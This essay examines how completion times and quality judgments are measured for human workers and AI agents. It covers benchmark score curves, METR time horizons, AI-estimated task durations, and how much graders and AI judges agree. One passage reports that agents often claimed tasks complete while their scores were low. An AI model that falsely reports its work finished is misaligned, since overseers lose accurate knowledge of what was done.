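AI agents are easier to study than people. A researcher can give an agent the same task many times without it remembering earlier attempts, and can score its work at intervals. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, using 77 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. The tasks include repairing a faulty analysis of climate data, making a database program faster, and surviving as long as possible against a superhuman chess program. Agents based on 15 AI models had up to three hours for each task. Every 30 minutes, a program scored their work from 0 to 1, with credit for partial progress.

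The mean score rose from 0.29 after 30 minutes to 0.43 at the end of the run. In 267 of the 693 runs in this comparison, the score rose by more than 0.05 after the first half hour, and in 181 it rose by that much after the first hour. Agents that never completed a task also improved on average, so the rise doesn't come only from late successes.

Li and colleagues found 65 runs that got worse, finishing more than 0.05 below their score at 30 or 60 minutes. Most of these were games and puzzles, where a bad move can spoil a good position and an agent can overwrite a useful result. Agents also misjudge whether they have finished. The test software checked each claim that a task was complete and sent the agent back to work if the claim was wrong. Runs that never passed produced 92% of the claims. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra typically made its first claim after seven minutes. An agent allowed to stop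 when it thought it was done would often have stopped while its score was still low.

The models' curves cross, as the two analysts' did. On the 47 tasks that mostly come from the benchmark's first version, GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol both averaged 0.53 after one hour. After three hours, GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly ahead, with 0.58 to GPT-6 Astra's 0.56. A one-hour limit would also have moved Tencent's hy4 from fourth to ninth by number of tasks solved, and DeepSeek V4 Pro from eighth to 13th. Hale's students kept much the same order when their time went from 30 minutes to 45, but going from one hour to three is a bigger change, and the models differ more in speed than the students did. One step, meaning one round of deciding on a command and running it, takes hy4 141 seconds and the fastest model 23. Hy4 needs fewer steps than GPT-5.6 Sol for a typical task that it solves, so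 its curve rises slowly when plotted against time but quickly when plotted against the number of steps.

Agents reread a growing record of their work at every step, so later hours cost more. The third hour accounted for about half of all spending but a fifth of the solved tasks, and a solution found in that hour cost about eight times as much as one found in the first. Li and colleagues treat that ratio as an upper limit because they ignored the discounts AI companies give for rereading the same text.

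Most of these tasks have an endpoint, since an agent that earns the full score has nothing left to do. The benchmark shows that agents' work improves with time, and sometimes deteriorates. Because of the endpoint, it is weaker evidence of how long an agent could keep improving a report or design that has no maximum score.

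## What a recorded completion time measures

A quality curve gives a completion time only once someone sets a target. People writing reports rarely get a numerical target, so they decide when to stop. The hours they record then depend on how much the result matters and how fast they work, as well as on the task.

### Deciding when to stop

Take a worker whose report has reached quality Q(t) = 100(1 − e^(−kt)) after t hours. The number k measures the worker's speed, and k = 0.25 gives the careful analyst's curve. Suppose that each point of quality is worth v dollars and an hour of work costs w dollars. After t hours, the report is improving at a rate of 100k · e^(−kt) points an hour. Another hour is worth its cost as long as that rate, multiplied by v, exceeds w. The worker should therefore stop when the two are equal:

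v · 100k · e^(−kt) = w

t = (1/k) · ln(100kv/w)

If a point is worth $10 and an hour costs $50, then 100kv/w is 5, and the analyst stops after 4 × ln(5), or 6.4 hours, with a quality of 80. If a point is worth $20 instead, the same analyst with the same request stops after 9.2 hours, with a quality of 90, so the recorded time is 43% longer. Each further doubling of the value adds another 2.8 hours.

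The stopping time also depends on how fast the person works. At the doubled value, someone who is twice as fast (k = 0.5) and charges twice as much would stop after 4.6 hours, with the same quality of 90. If this person charged only $50 an hour, it would be worth working for a total of 6.0 hours, to a quality of 95.

| Worker | Value of a point | Cost of an hour | Stops after | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
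| Careful analyst | $10 | $50 | 6.4 hours | 80 |
| Careful analyst | $20 | $50 | 9.2 hours | 90 |
| Twice as fast | $20 | $100 | 4.6 hours | 90 |
| Twice as fast | $20 | $50 | 6.0 hours | 95 |

A short time on a timesheet can mean that the worker was very good, or that the worker was slow and gave up. At the original $10 a point and $50 an hour, someone half as fast as the careful analyst works for 7.3 hours and reaches a quality of only 60. Someone a quarter as fast gives up after 3.6 hours, at a quality of 20, because the report is improving too slowly to justify another hour.

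People don't solve this equation before handing in a report, and Simon would have objected that they can't estimate the gains and costs in it. But his own account leads to much the same conclusion, because a worker who stops at the first draft that seems good enough will also take longer when high stakes raise the standard.

### Grant proposals

Grant proposals are an example of work where people choose how long to spend. Herbert, Barnett and colleagues (*On the time spent preparing grant proposals*, 2013) surveyed 285 researchers who had submitted 632 proposals to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council in March 2012. A new proposal took an average of 38 working days, and a resubmitted one took 28. They estimated that all 3,727 proposals the council received took a total of 550 working years, equivalent to A$66 million in salaries.

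About 21% of the proposals won funding, and those that took longer did no better. For every ten extra days the lead researcher spent, the chance of success was 9% lower, with a 95% credible interval from 22% lower to 4% higher. The data are compatible with a small benefit from extra time, no benefit, or a negative relationship.

The extra days were not necessarily wasted, because the stopping rule can produce longer times with worse work even when effort helps everyone. Suppose three people differ only in speed, a point of quality is worth $10, and an hour costs $50. The fastest stops after 4.6 hours with a quality of 90, the careful analyst after 6.4 hours with 80, and the slowest after 7.3 hours with 60. When they stop, all three are still improving their reports by 5 points an hour.

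Proposals differ in the same way. A researcher moving into a new field may need more days to write the application and still have a weaker case. Whether a proposal is funded is also a crude measure of its quality, since it can improve a lot and still fall below the funding line. Errors in the number of days researchers reported would tend to weaken any real relationship between time and funding. The survey also compares only the times that people chose, so it can't show how a proposal written in two days would have done. Powers and Fowles avoided most of these problems by assigning time limits to their essay writers, and they found a gain from extra time.

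The ten-day difference between new and resubmitted proposals also raises the problem of when to start timing. A resubmission begins with last year's draft, and the 28 days exclude the time spent on that draft. Most reports and designs also reuse earlier work, so their recorded times depend partly on whether that work is counted.

### Systematic reviews

Durations from public records are more objective than people's memories, but they may not measure work. In *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews*, Borah, Brown and colleagues (2017) looked at 195 completed reviews listed in PROSPERO, a registry where reviewers announce their plans in advance. The average review took 67 weeks from registration to publication and had five authors.

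Those 67 weeks are calendar time, including weeks when the authors were teaching, seeing patients or waiting for a journal. The registry doesn't record the hours each author worked. A review could have taken its team 300 hours or 3,000 over the same period. The reviews also varied in size, with literature searches returning from 27 to 92,020 records.

Borah and colleagues found that funded reviews took longer than those that reported no funding and had larger teams, averaging 6.8 people against 4.8. Their summary gives an average of 42 weeks for funded reviews and 26 for the others. Both figures are well below the overall average of 67 weeks, so they can't describe the same span, and only the direction of the difference is reliable. That direction fits the stopping rule, since funding makes another month of work cheaper for the team. Funders may also prefer bigger questions. Separating these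 explanations would require funding some teams at random among those working on the same question.

### Work that fills the time allowed

In 1955 the historian C. Northcote Parkinson joked that work expands to fill the time available for it. Psychologists Aronson and Gerard tested the idea in *Beyond Parkinson's Law* (1966) by giving people either five or 15 minutes for a task that needed about five. Everyone then did a similar task at their own pace, and those who had been given 15 minutes for the first task spent longer on the second.

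Someone who has to stay for 15 minutes gains little by finishing in five, which would explain slow work on the first task but not on the second. People seem to take the time they are given as a guide to how much work a task deserves, and then carry that standard to the next one. Bryan and Locke gave a similar explanation in *Parkinson's Law as a Goal-Setting Phenomenon* (1967). They found that people who had more time than they needed worked more slowly than people who had just enough, and attributed this to the goals that people set themselves in response to the limit.

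These were short laboratory tasks, so they give little evidence of how large the effect would be over a week. But the stopping rule assumes that extra hours always improve quality, whereas people in these experiments could slow down instead, so a longer recorded time needn't mean a better result. If a manager allows five days for a report and the analyst takes five days, the recorded time may reflect the manager's guess more than the work the report required.

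### How METR times people

METR avoids part of this problem by giving most tasks a target score and asking people to finish as quickly as possible. Workers then don't choose what quality to aim for, but how hard they try to reach the target still depends on how they are rewarded. Someone paid purely by the hour loses money by hurrying. A bonus for success encourages people to check the answer again before submitting it, which a bonus for speed discourages. These pay schemes would change v and w in the stopping rule, and therefore the completion time, without changing the task.

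*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how much the motivation of the people timed could affect a comparison with AI. People, like AI systems, fail more often on longer tasks, so the post estimates the task length at which an AI system's success rate equals that of the people METR timed. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, that length was 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The author doesn't take that figure literally, and notes that METR has acknowledged that the people it timed were not especially well incentivized. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the estimate would fall to 35.9 minutes.

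This comparison is unusually fragile because two curves that run almost side by side can cross nearly anywhere. METR's ordinary time horizon is much steadier because it compares the AI system's success rate with a fixed 50% and uses people only to put a time on each task. METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. But if better incentives had made everyone finish in half the time, the estimate would also have halved.

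METR leaves out failed attempts because, in its experience, people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. But if someone works for eight hours and fails, the task would probably have taken that person more than eight hours. Suppose two people finish a task in two and four hours, and a third gives up after eight. The geometric mean of the two successes is 2.8 hours. If the third person would have needed at least eight hours, the geometric mean for all three is at least four. Dropping the failure makes the task look shorter because it leaves only the people who found the task manageable.

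Survival analysis is the usual way to handle data in which some times are known only as minimums. Medical researchers use it when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they know only that those patients lived at least that long. In a reanalysis published on 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raised AI time horizons by 28 to 47%. This correction is probably too large if METR is right about why people failed, because someone quitting after an hour over a broken internet connection isn't evidence that the task is long.

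The geometric mean describes a typical successful person. The ordinary average, which METR estimates would be about 25% longer, is better for budgeting many such tasks, because slow workers add more time than quick ones save. The gap between the two averages also indicates how much people differ. If completion times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 25% gap means that about two-thirds of people finish within a factor of two of the geometric mean. The factor is 2.3 in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, which is reasonably close given that the gap is underestimated when only two or three people succeed at each task.

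**Which people.** Differences between groups of workers can be far larger than that. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix faults in METR's own code, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A repair that takes a maintainer 20 minutes might therefore be recorded as taking anywhere from 20 minutes to six hours, depending on who is timed. METR uses people without prior knowledge of the project, which is sensible because the AI agents lack it too. For a market report, the equivalent choice is between an analyst who has followed the industry for ten years and one who is new to it.

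**Missing times.** METR typically collects about four attempts per task. It had no usable measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks in its enlarged suite (about 66), often because too few people succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian note that it used an expert's value for these tasks instead. METR describes some of its values as expert estimates and others as times from quality-assurance tests, in which someone works through a task to check that it functions. Long tasks, which matter most for recent AI systems, are the most likely to lack a measured time.

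### Errors that change the trend

Multiplying every human time by the same number does not change the doubling time, but the doubling time does change if the percentage error grows or shrinks with task length.

Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with human times estimated by annotators. Among models from 2024, horizons doubled about every 70 days on that benchmark, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks. One possible reason is that the annotators estimated how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this may understate a contractor's time most on the easier problems, where much of the work is learning the code.

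Such an error would make the horizon seem to grow faster than it does. If a horizon appears to go from 15 minutes to four hours in 280 days, it appears to have doubled four times, or once every 70 days. If the 15-minute problems really take an hour, it has doubled only twice, or once every 140 days.

METR's suite could contain errors of this kind in either direction. Experts might overestimate how long hard tasks take, which would make progress look too fast. METR might also have given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make their measured times too short and progress look too slow. ErnestScribbler says this second bias is the only one that the published data can't test, and has asked METR for the data that would settle it. The other corrections barely changed the doubling time, and including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals on horizons by only 14%.

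METR's own note on the limits of the method includes a point from Tom Cunningham, a colleague there, that systematic errors in the times of long tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. Forecasts of the trend are even more sensitive to these errors. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four reasonable growth curves fit METR's data about equally well but give very different forecasts. Results on longer tasks should eventually distinguish between those curves, but only if the human times for those tasks are roughly right.

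### Times that experts and AI models estimate

Timing people becomes impractical as tasks get longer. Four attempts at each of ten tasks that take a working month would require about 6,700 hours of skilled labor, compared with 2,529 hours for all the attempts in METR's 2025 paper.

For the much longer tasks it added in November 2026, METR relies mostly on estimates. Kinniment and colleagues cover difficulty estimation and the timing of people in one appendix, and acknowledge in their title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure." The accuracy of an estimate for a month-long task is limited by the estimator's experience of similar work. For open-ended work, the estimator also has to assume a level of quality, and two experts who assume different levels will give different times even if they agree about everything else.

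AI models can produce estimates much more cheaply than experts. Epoch AI, a research group, used three of them to study the people who build Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. For each of 7,524 changes accepted into the project's public code, Epoch AI took the median of estimates from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro of how long one experienced engineer would need to produce exactly that change without AI. This method suits open-ended work in one respect, because the finished output sets the required quality, so nobody has to define a target in advance.

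The three models' estimates were close on which changes would take longest, with correlations between 0.95 and 0.98 on a logarithmic scale, but differed much more on the number of hours. On the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Asking the models to reason at length changed the median estimate by about 10% in a test on 20 changes, and giving them more tools made hardly any further difference. Nobody timed an engineer doing the same work unaided, so the estimates could be stable and still all be wrong by the same factor.

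Epoch AI's main result depends on that factor. Among 41 core contributors, 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026 produced work estimated to take at least 24 hours, and 25% produced work estimated to take at least 12. If the true times were double the estimates, the share of days with at least 24 hours of work would be 25% instead of 8%. The evidence for growth is stronger. In the third quarter of 2025, the first full quarter in the data, the shares were 0.7% for 24 hours and 7% for 12 hours.

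Epoch AI took the approach from Amy Deng at METR, whose check found AI estimates within a factor of two to three of people's estimates. Both sets of estimates are guesses, and Epoch AI cautions that the check doesn't apply directly to its own work, because Deng's models could read full records of the work they were estimating. Epoch AI also treats its figures as an upper limit on the time AI saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or something different. The same would be true of a 60-page market report that AI produced in an hour. A person might need three weeks to write those 60 pages, but might instead have used that time to write a better 15-page report.

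*weirdml time horizons* bases its trend on AI estimates of how long humans would take to solve a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. Horizons doubled roughly every five months between June 2023 and February 2026. This is fairly close to METR's long-run figure of about seven months, as one would expect if AI models rank tasks well and their estimates are wrong by a similar factor throughout. The post's author is unsure how much of another pattern in the results is real and how much comes from the estimates.

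### Inferring human time from AI performance

It is also possible to skip the estimates and work backward from how well AI models do. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, start with a table of which models succeeded at which tasks. They then fit a standard formula from item response theory:

log-odds of success = a · (θ − b)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. METR's formula has the same form, but with the logarithm of human time in place of b. Liu and colleagues instead calculate b from the results, so a task is difficult if most models fail it. These difficulty values have no natural unit, so they use METR's tasks to convert them to human time. On those tasks, human time was about 2.26 times as long for each extra unit of difficulty, and a straight line accounted for 81% of the variation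 in the logarithm of human time. They use this line to estimate a human time for tasks that don't have one.

They checked the method on Cybench, a set of security puzzles from competitions that recorded how long the first team took to solve each one. The inferred times were within a factor of two of the recorded ones for 92% of the puzzles. This is partly because the puzzles had broadly similar times, since the inferred times accounted for only 45% of the variation. Liu and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate the times from descriptions of the puzzles. The models were again better at ranking tasks than at estimating how long they take. Both got the order broadly right but consistently overestimated the times.

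They divided each of 38 machine learning competitions, in which an entry can always be improved, into three tasks: submitting a valid entry, scoring above the median, and winning a medal. The inferred human time was much shorter for a valid entry than for the other two. The method can therefore assign different times to different quality targets, which a single human time per task cannot do.

Using the inferred times to calculate a time horizon is circular. A time horizon is meant to show how AI success changes with the time people need. If the human times are inferred from AI success, models will fail more often on the "longer" tasks because those tasks were assigned longer times based on model failures. No result on the new benchmark could then show that difficulty for AI doesn't increase with human time.

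Tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. A model that succeeds half the time on two-minute visual tasks would succeed half the time on software tasks lasting between 80 minutes and three hours and 20 minutes. Inferring human times from a line fitted to software tasks would therefore give the visual tasks a human time of an hour or more, although a person does them in two minutes. The model's horizon on the visual tasks would then look normal, hiding the weakness that METR found by using people's actual times. Nguyen and Fithian found that two-minute and 30-minute software tasks are about equally difficult for AI, so the method can't reliably distinguish them even within software.

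Liu and colleagues' six-month doubling time is less independent support for METR's trend than they suggest. They take their unit of time from METR's tasks, and they argue for a straight line partly because METR's horizons grow exponentially. The line does fit METR's measured times well, which is real evidence because the fit could have been poor. Nobody has tested whether the same line holds for kinds of work in which people haven't been timed.

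Liu and colleagues also applied the line to GDPval, a collection of professional tasks from 44 occupations. They describe it as open-ended, and because no program could score the results, they had Gemini 3 Pro judge them. With a stricter judge, fewer models would succeed and the inferred human time for every task would rise, even though people would need no more time to do the work.

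## Who decides that the work is good enough

If people have to satisfy the stricter judge too, their times rise. Suppose two editors both accept reports at 80 marks out of 100, but one marks good reports about ten points lower than the other. The careful analyst satisfies the lenient editor after 6.4 hours. A report that gets 80 from the strict editor would get about 90 from the lenient one, so the same analyst needs 9.2 hours to satisfy the strict editor on the same request.

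Evaluator severity is how much harder one judge is to satisfy than another, given the same output. It is fairly easy to correct for. Judges also disagree about what makes the work good, and that is not easy to correct for.

### Dimension, level and judge

Before anyone can call a piece of work a success, somebody has to choose the criteria, the standard for meeting them, and the judge.

Whether work passes can depend entirely on which dimension is graded. In *FigmaEval*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had AI agents design app screens in Figma, a professional design program. Averaged over 84 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned 87.5% of the available marks for layout but only 69.9% for the state of the design file, meaning sensible layer names and a structure that a colleague could edit. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 earned 86.6% for layout and 86.4% for the file. With a pass mark of 80%, Astra's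 average work would be good enough for someone who needs only a picture of the app, but not for someone who has to take over the file.

The same judge can require different levels of quality on the same dimension. A client may want a layout good enough to show at a meeting, or one good enough to launch.

The choice of judge also matters. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compared expert and lay readers' preferences between human and AI prose. When the AI models worked from examples in a prompt, experts preferred the human writing 82.7% of the time and lay readers 44.0% of the time. If success means being chosen at least half the time, the AI writing succeeded with lay readers and failed with experts. Lay readers mostly said they chose a text because it flowed well or was easy to follow. After the researchers trained models further on high-quality books, both groups preferred the AI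 writing, experts 62.2% of the time and lay readers 68.9%. The gap between expert and lay judgments therefore changed with the models' training, so a single measurement of it can't be used to correct all results.

### Ratings, rubrics, comparisons and acceptance

An absolute rating, such as a mark out of ten, gives a level of quality that researchers can use directly as a target, but judges use scales differently. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025), in *DesignPref*, showed 20 professional designers the same 600 pairs of app screens and asked whether one screen was "better" or "much better" than the other. One designer chose "better" for 6% of the pairs and another chose it for 99.5%, so a target of "much better" would mean almost nothing without specifying which designer was judging.

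A rubric is a list of points that the work should satisfy. Huang and colleagues' rubric has 22 criteria worth 53 marks in total. To test whether this detail helped, they measured how often three AI models preferred the same design as a professional who didn't know which AI had made each one. With a single overall score, the models matched the professionals in 65.6% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Scoring six broad dimensions raised this to 71.2%, and the full rubric raised it to 76.6%.

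*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading written legal answers, likewise concludes that a rubric written for the specific task improves agreement between automatic and human graders more than anything else. It also recommends rubrics because they let a student contest a grade by pointing to the criterion that an examiner misapplied, which is difficult with only a mark of 6 out of 10.

A rubric's author makes contestable decisions about how much each quality matters. In *FigmaEval*, the organization of information is worth up to 15 marks and consistency between screens is worth four. A client who cares mainly about consistency would want different weights. A rubric also gives open-ended work an artificial endpoint, because a design that satisfies every criterion gets full marks even if a designer could still improve it.

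In pairwise comparison, judges only have to say which of two outputs is better. *UI-Bench* (2025), which ranks AI tools that build apps, uses this method because designers read rating scales differently and let earlier examples influence their marks. The standard way to turn the choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = score of A − score of B

If A scores one point more than B, judges should choose A 73% of the time. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analyzed 101 sets of comparisons and found that ten comparisons per item are generally enough, which is fewer than people used to think. For 100 reports, that means 500 comparisons, since each one involves two reports. They also advise requiring a reliability of 0.8 rather than the customary 0.7. Reliability here is roughly how closely a different group of judges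 would reproduce the scores. It can be high even when individual judges often disagree, because their errors partly cancel.

Comparing pieces of work with each other can't show whether any of them is good enough, because the best one may still be bad. To find out, researchers have to include work of known quality, such as a report that a client accepted, and ask whether the AI's report is better. GDPval, for instance, compares AI output with a professional's.

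The last method is acceptance by the person who has to use the work. Open-ended work often ends this way in practice, and nobody has to write down which quality matters, how good the work must be or who judges it. But a yes or no doesn't show which standard the person applied, and the answer may depend on the price or on office politics. It also doesn't show how consistent the person is, because clients seldom review the same report twice.

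### How often judges agree

*Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) is the classic study of disagreement between graders. In it, 300 essays by college freshmen were graded by 53 readers: English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The readers had no common standard because the researchers wanted to see the differences of opinion that ordinary grading conceals. Out of nine possible grades, every essay received at least five different ones, and 94% received at least seven.

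Those figures overstate the disagreement, because with 53 readers, a few eccentrics are enough to spread an essay's grades across most of the scale. The median correlation between two readers is more informative. It was 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If grades follow a bell curve, two readers with that correlation would agree on which of two essays is better about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

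Averaging grades makes them much more consistent. If the correlation between two readers' grades were typically 0.31, the average grade from nine readers would correlate at about 0.8 with the average from nine others. But averaging doesn't resolve disagreements between readers who want different things. Diederich and colleagues found that more than half of the variation in grades was random or peculiar to one reader, but most of the systematic differences came from five "schools of thought" about what makes writing good. These schools don't seem to have matched readers' professions closely, since readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another.

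Agreement on creative and professional work has stayed low in more recent studies. Peng and colleagues' designers chose the same screen 62.4% of the time. Researchers often report such results as Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The designers agreed 62.4% of the time, and chance would give 50%, so kappa is 0.25. When Peng and colleagues also counted how strongly the designers preferred a screen, agreement fell to 38.6%, against about 31% by chance, and kappa fell to 0.11. A table in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects similar figures from earlier research. Reviewers of manuscripts had an average kappa of 0.17 across 48 studies. When picking the better of two excerpts, readers with graduate training in creative writing reached 0.42 and lay readers reached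 0.08. Those two kappas correspond to 71% and 54% agreement if each excerpt was equally likely to be picked.

Experts often disagreed when comparing research reports written by AI agents. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with graduate degrees judged ten pairs of reports, and two people who saw the same pair chose the same report 58% of the time. An AI judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time (95% confidence interval: 54% to 80%).

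An AI can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. Suppose that in every pair of reports, 70% of experts prefer one and 30% prefer the other. Two random experts will then agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A judge who always sides with the majority will match a given expert 70% of the time, so 68% is close to the best possible score. If some pairs are more contested than others, the best possible score is slightly lower.

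Agreement can be much higher. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), which evaluates AI-written literature reviews, experts agreed on overall usefulness 86% of the time. This may be because the reviews differed more in quality than the research reports did, since judges agree easily when one piece is plainly better. Agreement rates depend on the outputs being judged as well as on the judges. Peng and colleagues, for example, found 72% agreement on screens with forms to fill in, but only 54 to 57% on login screens and a few other types.

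The table puts these results on one scale. A coin toss would give 50% in every row.

| Work | Judges | How often they choose the same one |
|---|---|---|
| Freshman essays (Diederich and colleagues) | Two readers | About 60%, converted from the correlation |
| App screens (Peng and colleagues) | Two designers | 62% |
| AI research reports (*The Alien Space of Science*) | Two experts | 58% |
| AI research reports (*The Alien Space of Science*) | An AI judge and an expert | 68% |
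| Literature reviews (*LitReview Arena*) | Two experts | 86% |
| App designs (Huang and colleagues) | AI judges with a rubric and a designer | 77% |

A rate of about 60% can arise in different ways. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judges who choose at random, judges who share a weak preference but apply it erratically, and groups of judges with consistent but incompatible tastes. Adding judges helps if they share a weak preference. If they fall into groups with incompatible tastes, adding judges only measures the size of each group more precisely, and a report may take three days to satisfy one group and six to satisfy another.

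Zhu and colleagues had two panels of five designers rank posters, logos and other graphics made by AI. On every criterion, the rankings were too consistent to be random, and agreement fell between what people show when ranking sushi and when rating films. Designers agreed about twice as much on typography and spatial accuracy as on color harmony. The nine existing AI judges that the researchers tested did badly, and none matched the panel's majority more than 55% of the time. These judges were openly available models and specialized scoring programs, without a detailed rubric like Huang and colleagues', so the contrast with *FigmaEval* can't be attributed to any single cause.

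AI judges can also agree with one another for bad reasons. In *LitReview Arena*, two AI judges agreed more than 70% of the time on every dimension, even where they matched experts poorly. The paper suggests that both rewarded fluency and formatting and gave too little weight to whether the cited literature supported the claims. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 AI judges marked the same 15 answers to law questions from Thailand. They agreed well where the marking rules covered both the result and the reasoning. Where the rules did not cover the reasoning, the examiners split between two coherent readings, while the AI judges overwhelmingly adopted the majority's reading. Replacing the examiners with AI judges would have hidden this unresolved disagreement.

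### The many-facet Rasch model

Exam boards have long had to deal with the fact that some examiners are harsher than others. One of their tools is the many-facet Rasch model, which extends the kind of formula behind METR's success curve. Thomas Eckes, who works on tests of German as a foreign language, explains it in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009). For two neighboring grades, the model is:

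log-odds of the higher grade = ability − task difficulty − evaluator severity − grade threshold

All four terms are in log-odds, so they can be added and subtracted. Suppose an analyst with an ability of 1.5 takes on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and a judge of average severity (0) will grade the report as poor, acceptable or excellent. The threshold for a grade is how hard it is to get that grade instead of the one below it. Here it is −1 for acceptable and 1.5 for excellent.

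The log-odds of "acceptable" over "poor" are 1.5 − 0.5 − 0 − (−1), or 2, so "acceptable" is about 7.4 times as likely as "poor." The log-odds of "excellent" over "acceptable" are 1.5 − 0.5 − 0 − 1.5, or −0.5, so "excellent" is about 0.6 times as likely as "acceptable." Since the three chances must add up to 100%, they come to 8%, 57% and 35%. A judge with a severity of 1 lowers both log-odds by 1, and a judge with a severity of −1 raises both by 1:

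| Judge | Severity | Poor | Acceptable | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | −1 | 2% | 37% | 61% |
| Average | 0 | 8% | 57% | 35% |
| Severe | 1 | 23% | 63% | 14% |

If success means "acceptable" or better, the analyst succeeds 98% of the time with the lenient judge and 77% of the time with the severe one. If it means "excellent," the figures are 61% and 14%. The success rates alone don't show whether the judge was more severe, the analyst less able or the task harder. The model can separate these explanations if the judges mark overlapping sets of work. When judges mark a single output and its author's ability doesn't matter, the output's quality can replace ability in the formula. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) makes this substitution for judges of written summaries.

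Real raters can differ in severity more than those in the example. Eckes analyzed the marks that 18 trained specialists gave to essays by 307 learners of German. Their severity ranged from −2.24 (most lenient) to 2.40 (most severe). If an essay can get only one of two neighboring grades, and an average rater is equally likely to give either, the most lenient rater gives the higher grade 90% of the time and the most severe rater 8% of the time.

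Differences in severity also explain some disagreements that look irreconcilable. One pair of raters gave the same grade to only five of the 21 essays they both marked. The same rater gave the higher grade to all the other 16, and the two raters' marks had a correlation of 0.66. They largely agreed about which essays were better, so adjusting for each rater's severity would remove much of the disagreement. Another pair agreed on two of 20 essays, but their marks had a correlation of only 0.21 and a kappa of zero.

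*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied the model to 12 AI judges that marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human marks and the most severe averaged 189 below. Yet all 12 had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, because raising or lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change a correlation. *DRBench Pro* (2026) reported rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.83 between AI-based scores for 72 research reports and the average ratings of three experts. For the same reason, these show that the AI can put reports in order, but not that it can tell when one is good enough.

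The difference matters when essays are judged against a pass mark. With one severe AI judge and a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed under the human marks but failed under the AI's. After Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human marks to estimate and remove that judge's average offset, wrongful failures fell to 10%, but 16% of the essays now passed when they should have failed. Changing the model can also change the standard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 had, so switching a benchmark from one to the other would have made quality appear to fall sharply when it had not changed.

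### Judges who value different things

The Rasch model represents each judge's severity with one number and assumes that all judges would rank the work in the same order. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) explains that the model gives better students a higher chance of passing, however harsh or lenient the judge is.

Suppose one market report scores 90 for depth and 50 for readability, while another scores 60 and 80. An investor who gives depth 80% of the weight scores them 82 and 64 overall. A newspaper editor who gives readability 80% of the weight scores them 58 and 76. With a pass mark of 70, the investor accepts only the deep report and the editor only the readable one. A more lenient editor would raise both scores equally, and so would still prefer the readable report.

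Peng and colleagues asked designers to explain their choices on 106 pairs of screens that had split the group almost evenly. The designers often considered the same features and drew opposite conclusions. Some wanted a calm screen with few options, while others thought such screens were underpowered. Some found dark colors premium, and others trusted light ones more. Eckes describes similar divisions among trained essay raters, some of whom concentrate on vocabulary and syntax while others give more weight to correctness or fluency.

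Researchers can extend the model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* includes a term for the dimension judged, because creativity, say, may be harder to score well on than grammar. That term is the same for every judge, so it can't represent the disagreement between the investor and the editor. Eckes discusses terms for particular combinations, such as one rater's extra harshness on one criterion. These capture such disagreements, but the judge then no longer has a single severity that researchers could subtract from every score.

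Subtracting each AI judge's average offset removed only part of the error in Sunkavalli's data, reducing the typical error from 191 points to 160. Differences in the judges' average severity accounted for 16.7% of the variation in scores, and differences in how particular judges treated particular essays accounted for another 14.3%. Human readers also differ in both ways. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers of Korean essays all gave higher average marks to every AI model than to the students. But they ranked the models differently, and the advantage they gave an AI model over the students ranged from 9 points to 31.

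### When the tests pass and the maintainers object

In software, the results of automated tests can be compared with the judgment of the people who maintain the program. In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, which are open-source programs. Five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025 wrote the changes for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed only changes that had passed the benchmark's automated tests, and METR counted the rest as failures. The maintainers used the usual review website and weren't told who or what had written each change.

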